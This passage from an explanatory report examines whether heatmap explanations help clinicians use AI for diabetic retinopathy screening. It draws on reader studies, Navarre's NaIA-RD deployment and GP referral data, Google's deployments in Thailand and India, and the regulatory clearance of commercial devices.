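All five explanations added something, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if explanations had no effect, so the true average may well be above zero. But in at least two of the five experiments, on melanoma and brain scans, doctors always saw the explanation last, after they had practised on the task, and the same may be true of the Tübingen study. Researchers are also more likely to publish an explanation that seemed to work. A gain of about one point for a typical heatmap is a reasonable guess, and the prediction alone gives several times as much.

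*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes an experiment in which participants tried to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. One group saw the AI's predictions, and the other also saw heatmaps and scores for each region of the face. Participants found the support useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their diagnoses.

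The evidence is also limited, despite the number of studies. In the review that describes the neurosurgeons, only eight studies (about 16%) had a low risk of bias. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviews 20 studies of AI for scans at the bedside or in a clinic. Fifteen did not mention explanations, two showed them to clinical users, and none tested whether explanations changed a clinical decision.

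## Records from working screening programmes

In the reader studies, doctors judged a fixed set of images, and no patient's care depended on their answers. Screening programmes keep records of real decisions over many years. The University Hospital of Navarre, in Spain, built integrated gradients into the screening software its doctors have used since July 2020. The hospital's records cover more than 42,000 screenings from before and after the change. The software as a whole probably helped, but the hospital introduced the marks on the photographs together with several other features, so nobody can tell how much the marks contributed. Google's system for DR has screened far more patients, but the published summaries of its use don't mention heatmaps.

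### Screening in Navarre before the software

The hospital set up its programme in 2015 and photographs the retinas of its patients with type 2 diabetes every year. A nurse usually takes two pictures of each eye, one centred on the macula and one on the optic disc. One of four specially trained general practitioners (GPs) then grades the pictures remotely on the five-level scale. The GP refers the patient if an eye shows more than mild DR or if the pictures are too poor to grade.

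A referral in Navarre goes to an ophthalmologist, who looks at the same pictures and decides whether the patient needs an eye examination in person. A GP's false alarm therefore takes up some of the ophthalmologist's reading time, but the patient doesn't have to travel.

The team's paper, *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, compares 122 of the GPs' decisions from 2019 with the majority view of three ophthalmologists. The GPs had referred about 13 of the 30 patients who needed to be referred, a sensitivity of 43% (confidence interval 27% to 63%). The new software, NaIA-RD, reached a sensitivity of 94% on the same patients. Its specificity was 91.3%, about three points below the GPs'.

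### From attributions to circles

NaIA-RD combines three neural networks. The first identifies which part of the retina a picture shows, the second checks whether the picture is good enough to grade, and the third estimates the probability of more than mild DR. The software then proposes referral for DR, referral because the pictures can't be graded, or no referral. It marks the picture only when it proposes referral for DR, and the marking takes four steps.

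1. It computes integrated gradients for the picture, scaled to 700 by 700 pixels, with the Captum library. It uses 20 points between the baseline and the picture.
2. It groups the high-scoring pixels that lie close together, using a clustering algorithm called OPTICS. Pixels in a group can be at most 23 pixels apart, and a group needs at least four of them.
3. It reduces each group to a circle with a centre and a radius.
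4. The hospital's information system draws the circles on the picture as standard medical-image annotations.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients generally needs at least 20 steps, but the Navarre software may need fewer because it uses Gaussian quadrature, as Google's cloud service does. Small errors in the scores also matter less here, because the GP sees only where the high scores are.

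The grouping step removes the isolated specks that integrated gradients scatters over healthy tissue, which are one of the method's main drawbacks, but it could also remove real lesions. By Krause and colleagues' estimate, a microaneurysm would fill about six pixels at this size, so it would get a circle only if most of those pixels scored highly. This does little harm in Navarre, because an eye with only microaneurysms doesn't need a referral.

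A circle also leaves the lesion visible, unlike the coloured overlays that the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study complained about. But the GP doesn't see the scores, and all circles look alike, so the GP can't tell which one contributed most to the proposal. The circles also don't show what type of lesion they mark. The team writes that the circles usually mark signs of DR such as haemorrhages, but doesn't report a count like the one the Tübingen researchers made for their boxes.

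### Why the circles appear only with a referral for DR

The team took this rule from Google's 2019 experiment. It understood Sayres and colleagues to have concluded that heatmaps can make graders more accurate and confident but also slower, and that software should therefore show them only for positive predictions.

Reading time is a weak reason for the rule, because assistance slowed Google's doctors on every kind of eye. Their loss of accuracy on eyes without DR is the better reason, but the Navarre team doesn't mention it when explaining its choice.

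NaIA-RD also puts circles on healthy eyes that its network wrongly flags, and it flags quite a few because its developers set the threshold low. The network proposes referral when the estimated probability of referable DR passes 10%. On the team's validation pictures, this threshold gave a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 95.9%. If 70 of 1,000 eyes had referable disease, close to the share the team assumed when it planned its tests, the software would put circles on about 63 of those eyes and about 38 of the other 930. More than a third of the eyes with circles would then have no referable disease.

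The number that accompanies the circles may make these eyes look worse. The developers thought that a proposal to refer a patient with a 10% probability of disease would confuse people, so they stretched the scale until the threshold fell at 0.5. If $p$ is the estimated probability and is above the threshold, the displayed score is

$$s = 0.5\left(1 + \frac{p - 0.1}{1 - 0.1}\right)$$

When the network estimates a 20% probability of referable DR, the eye gets a score of about 0.56. The scores rank eyes in the same order as the probabilities, so they are sufficient for sorting. But a GP who mistakes 0.56 for a probability would think disease more likely than not.

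### Referrals before and after July 2020

The GPs now see the software's proposal before they look at the pictures. To measure the effect, the team ran NaIA-RD on pictures from 19,828 patients screened before July 2020 and compared its proposals with what the GPs had decided at the time. The team then followed 22,962 patients screened afterwards.

The GPs' agreement with the software rose from a kappa of 0.2 in 2019 to 0.48 in 2023. The GPs referred 13.3% fewer patients in 2022 and 2023 than in 2018 and 2019, while the share of all screened patients whom the ophthalmologists called in for an examination rose from 3.08% to 4.65%. A referral in the later years was about 1.7 times as likely to lead to an examination.

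This is the strongest result from Navarre. The ophthalmologists had fewer pictures to read, whereas they would have had more if the GPs had only become quicker to refer. The increase also reversed a decline in the share of patients called in, from the programme's first years to a low of 2.58%.

However, picture quality also changed. NaIA-RD classified 12.2% of the screenings as ungradable in 2019, 20.9% in 2021 and 7% in 2023. The team suspects that the pandemic contributed to the peak. Better pictures in the last two years would have reduced referrals even without the software. Some patients may also have missed a screening during the pandemic and returned with more advanced disease, which would have raised the number of examinations.

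The study had no control group, and the team acknowledges that it can't attribute the improvement to NaIA-RD alone. The team also didn't measure whether patients kept more of their sight.

The ophthalmologists' decisions are also not a fully independent check, because the hospital's system stores the circles with the pictures and the ophthalmologists may have seen them too when deciding.

### Four GPs and the same software

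The four GPs responded very differently. The table covers July 2020 to the end of 2023.

| GP | Screenings read | Accepted proposals to refer | Accepted proposals not to refer | Patients referred | Patients called in for an examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,543 | 23.4% | 99.9% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6,902 | 61.2% | 98.0% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5,089 | 86.6% | 94.6% | 29.2% | 13.3% |
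| 4 | 428 | 29.1% | 98.5% | 11.7% | 6.1% |

*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* concludes that the software raised the sensitivity of three of the four GPs. The team inferred this because GPs who agreed more with the software also found more patients who needed an examination. It didn't measure each GP's sensitivity before and after. For individual GPs, it tracked agreement with the software over time, and the referral and examination rates in the table come only from the later period. GP 1's kappa, for example, rose from 0.05 in 2019 to between 0.20 and 0.32 afterwards.

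That inference depends on the GPs reading similar patients. The team says that each GP got a random selection, and the table supports this. Given the acceptance and referral rates, NaIA-RD must have proposed referral for about 27% of GP 1's screenings, 25% of GP 2's and 29% of GP 3's. The software was therefore giving these three GPs nearly the same advice, but they responded to it differently. The rate was about 37% for GP 4, who left the programme in 2021, probably because that doctor worked only while the pictures were at their worst.

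Out of 1,000 patients, GP 1 would refer 63, and the ophthalmologists would call in 38 of them. GP 3, who followed the software more closely, would refer 292, and the ophthalmologists would call in 133. That is 95 more examinations, but also 134 more sets of pictures that an ophthalmologist reads without calling the patient in. The difference affects many people because GP 1 read almost half of all the screenings. Part of it may come from timing, because a GP who did most of their reading in 2021 would have seen more poor pictures, and that was also the year with the most examinations (9.29% of patients).

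The team couldn't find out why some GPs contradicted the software so much more often than others, but suggests it was because the programme lacked a standard protocol and some GPs trusted AI more.

### Proposals that the GPs rejected

Overall, the GPs accepted 49.3% of the software's proposals to refer and 98.1% of its proposals not to. They rejected roughly 3,100 referral proposals. To find out whether the software or the GPs had been right, an ophthalmologist graded 328 of these cases from 2020 and 2021 in a blind review and classified 306 (93%) as referable.

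The 93% figure covers only cases in which the GP had seen mild DR, which the team chose because it considered them the most difficult and meaningful. The software may have been wrong more often in patients in whom the GP saw no disease. A single ophthalmologist also did all the grading, and the sample contained only cases that the software had flagged for referral. Including some other cases would have let the team check whether this ophthalmologist tended to call borderline eyes referable.

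Even so, these 306 cases are the closest the records come to evidence about the circles. In each, the GP judged the pictures good enough to grade and saw some damage. When the software had proposed referral for DR, the GP had also seen circles but still graded the eye as mild. A GP who mistook a small haemorrhage for a microaneurysm would give that grade. A circle round the spot wouldn't correct the mistake, but a label giving the type of lesion might.

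The team also found 180 cases in which a GP referred a patient whom the software would have sent home. The ophthalmologists saw no DR in 150 of them, mild DR in 12 and moderate DR in 2. They graded one as severe, but an ophthalmologist who checked the pictures found no sign of disease, and the team attributed the grade to a data error. Most of the rest were ungradable. The counts don't quite agree, since the categories add up to 194, not 180, and an acceptance rate of 98.1% implies about 320 rejected proposals.

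From this the team concludes that NaIA-RD has missed no case of sight-threatening DR that a GP referred, and that it could safely do the first reading alone. But if the software proposes no referral and the GP agrees, no ophthalmologist sees the pictures, so a missed case stays hidden until the patient's next screening or until they lose sight. The GPs' agreement is weak evidence that nothing was missed. They saw the software's proposal before deciding, they accepted nearly all of its proposals not to refer, and in 2019 they had caught fewer than half of the referable patients unaided. Checking a random sample of patients whom both had cleared would be a much better test.

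If the software worked alone, it would cut total readings by a factor of 4.27 but send 1.84 times as many patients to the ophthalmologists. The GPs would no longer read the pictures, so they would not see any circles.

### Why nobody can isolate the effect of the circles

NaIA-RD's GPs received five new things in July 2020, and each could have changed their decisions:

- a proposal with a score, which they read before looking at the pictures
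- a clinical report that the system writes automatically if the GP accepts the proposal
- a worklist that they can sort by the score or by the type of proposal
- a version of each picture with stronger contrast
- circles, for patients whom the software proposes to refer for DR

If the reader studies are a good guide, the proposal is the most likely cause of most of the change. The stronger contrast could also explain any increase in how often the GPs found lesions. In the team's published example, two haemorrhages near the macula stand out more clearly in the enhanced picture, which may be enough help for a GP. Sorting patients by score also matters, because a GP who opens twenty high-scoring patients in a row expects disease in the next one, whether or not the picture has circles.

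The acceptance rates can't settle the question either, because they combine referral proposals based on DR, which come with circles, with proposals based on ungradable pictures, which don't. In 2021, the software proposed referral for 35% of screenings, and about 60% of those proposals were for pictures it classified as ungradable. The GPs responded to the poor pictures by looking for disease in ones they would previously have rejected. GP 1 turned down three in four referral proposals, and many of those may have concerned blurred pictures rather than circled lesions.

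Publishing the acceptance rates for the two kinds of proposal separately would help, but the comparison would still be unfair, because judging whether a picture is readable is a different task from judging whether a spot is a haemorrhage. The hospital could get a clear answer by hiding the circles for a random half of the patients whom the software proposes to refer for DR and changing nothing else. This should be technically easy because the circles are separate annotations. With several thousand new screenings a year, the hospital would soon have more cases than any of the reader studies.

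### Google's system in Thai clinics

Google tried its own DR system in clinics around the time its heatmap experiment appeared. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. The nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to an ophthalmologist. They emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks and usually got the results one or two weeks later. Many could tell that a retina was abnormal but not how severe the problem was. One said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

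Beede and colleagues report that the nurses hoped the system would help them learn to assess DR better and prove their readings to doctors who dismissed them. A grade alone serves neither purpose very well, because "moderate" doesn't tell a nurse which spot made the difference, and a sceptical doctor may want to see the lesion. Marks on the photograph might have helped with both, although a map that also marked healthy tissue could have taught the nurses to look for the wrong signs.

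It isn't known whether the nurses saw any such marks. The study's abstract doesn't mention heatmaps, and neither does *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), a Google blog post about the same visits. Beede describes a system that let nurses identify a positive result immediately and with confidence, which a grade without a heatmap could also allow.

The problems the researchers found came earlier in the process. The system rejected pictures below a certain quality. MIT Technology Review reported that it rejected more than a fifth of the pictures it was given, because nurses worked quickly and often in poor light. Patients with rejected pictures were told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which nurses resented when they could see no disease in the picture. Slow internet connections also delayed results, and one nurse said her clinic had screened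 only ten patients in two hours.

A heatmap would not have solved any of these problems, because a rejected picture has no grade to explain. Google changed the procedure. Beede reports that eye specialists began to review ungradable pictures together with the patient's records, so patients were no longer automatically required to travel.

Google and its Thai partners tested the system's accuracy alongside this fieldwork. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening*, analysed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system immediately gave its interpretation and a referral recommendation, and a retina specialist later read every image as a safeguard. The table compares the two on vision-threatening DR.

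| | System | Retina specialists who checked the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

Raumviboonsuk and colleagues measured how well the system and the specialists graded, and only the difference in sensitivity was significant (P = 0.024). Their abstract doesn't mention heatmaps. The trial couldn't have shown the value of heatmaps even if the nurses had seen them, because it didn't compare patients screened with and without them. The system referred or flagged 31.5% of the patients for DR, macular oedema, an ungradable picture or poor eyesight, which was enough to keep the specialists busy.

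### Google's system in India

The same system is now a product called Automated Retinal Disease Assessment (ARDA). In 2018 Google's sister company Verily obtained a CE mark for it, which allows a medical device to be sold in the European Union. ARDA screened its first patient in Madurai, in southern India, and had screened more than 200,000 people worldwide by the time Google published *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*. Google lists five lessons from the rollout, none of them about explaining ARDA's grades. They concern the quality of training data, the mix of people on the team, testing in real clinics, fitting the system into daily work and monitoring it after launch.

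The most recent and largest report, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), also measures accuracy. It used a random sample of 4,537 patients from the more than 600,000 whom ARDA had screened in India. For severe or proliferative disease, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, which still calls for a referral, so Brant and colleagues put the rate of clinically important misses at zero. They recommend that all makers of automated screening systems monitor their products after launch and publish the results. Their summary doesn't describe what clinic staff saw on the screen.

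Google may have left heatmaps out because of the results of its 2019 experiment, or it may have shown them and not thought them worth reporting. The published summaries are consistent with either explanation.

### Authorised devices and what regulators ask for

Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* lists three systems cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA): LumineticsCore, EyeArt and Aeye-DS. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, was cleared first, in 2018. In a trial of 900 primary care patients, it detected more than mild diabetic retinopathy (DR) with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. EyeArt, cleared in 2020, had a sensitivity of 95.5%. According to the review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, EyeArt is also cleared for vision-threatening DR, and an earlier version reached 91.3% sensitivity and 91.1% specificity in more than 100,000 screening visits.

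All of these figures describe accuracy, as did the targets for the LumineticsCore trial. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* notes that the company's researchers had discussed the targets with the FDA and aimed to beat 85.0% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. None of this establishes whether the FDA has asked any manufacturer for a heatmap, or what the three systems show on screen.

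Screening programmes that use IDx-DR or EyeArt probably have little demand for heatmaps, because these systems can do the first reading without a human grader. A heatmap is meant for someone who can look at the photograph and overrule the system, which primary care staff often can't do. They need to know whether to send the patient to an eye doctor, who could use a heatmap but will examine the eye anyway.

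The evidence is better for Europe. Before it built NaIA-RD, the Navarre hospital looked for a product to buy and considered six devices that already had a CE mark: IDx-DR, EyeArt, Retmarker, OphtAI, RetCAD and SELENA+. Few of them offered interpretable results or enhanced pictures. If most of the six got the mark without such features, a heatmap can't be a general requirement for it. The team relied on public information from before 2024 and didn't contact the manufacturers, so it may have missed such features in some devices.

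European rules may have indirectly encouraged the Navarre hospital to use integrated gradients. They allow a hospital to make a medical device for its own use only if no equivalent is on the market. The hospital's requirements included interpretability, as well as support for its cameras, its patients and its way of taking pictures. The lack of explanations in commercial products was therefore one of several grounds for the hospital to build its own device.

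Regulators don't require evidence of how a device changes clinicians' decisions, which is the most important question for heatmaps. According to the Navarre team, a manufacturer can get a CE mark or FDA approval without a trial in working clinics, so such trials are very rare. Accuracy on a manufacturer's own test set is also a poor guide to performance elsewhere. The team cites a comparison of seven algorithms already in clinical use, whose sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%.
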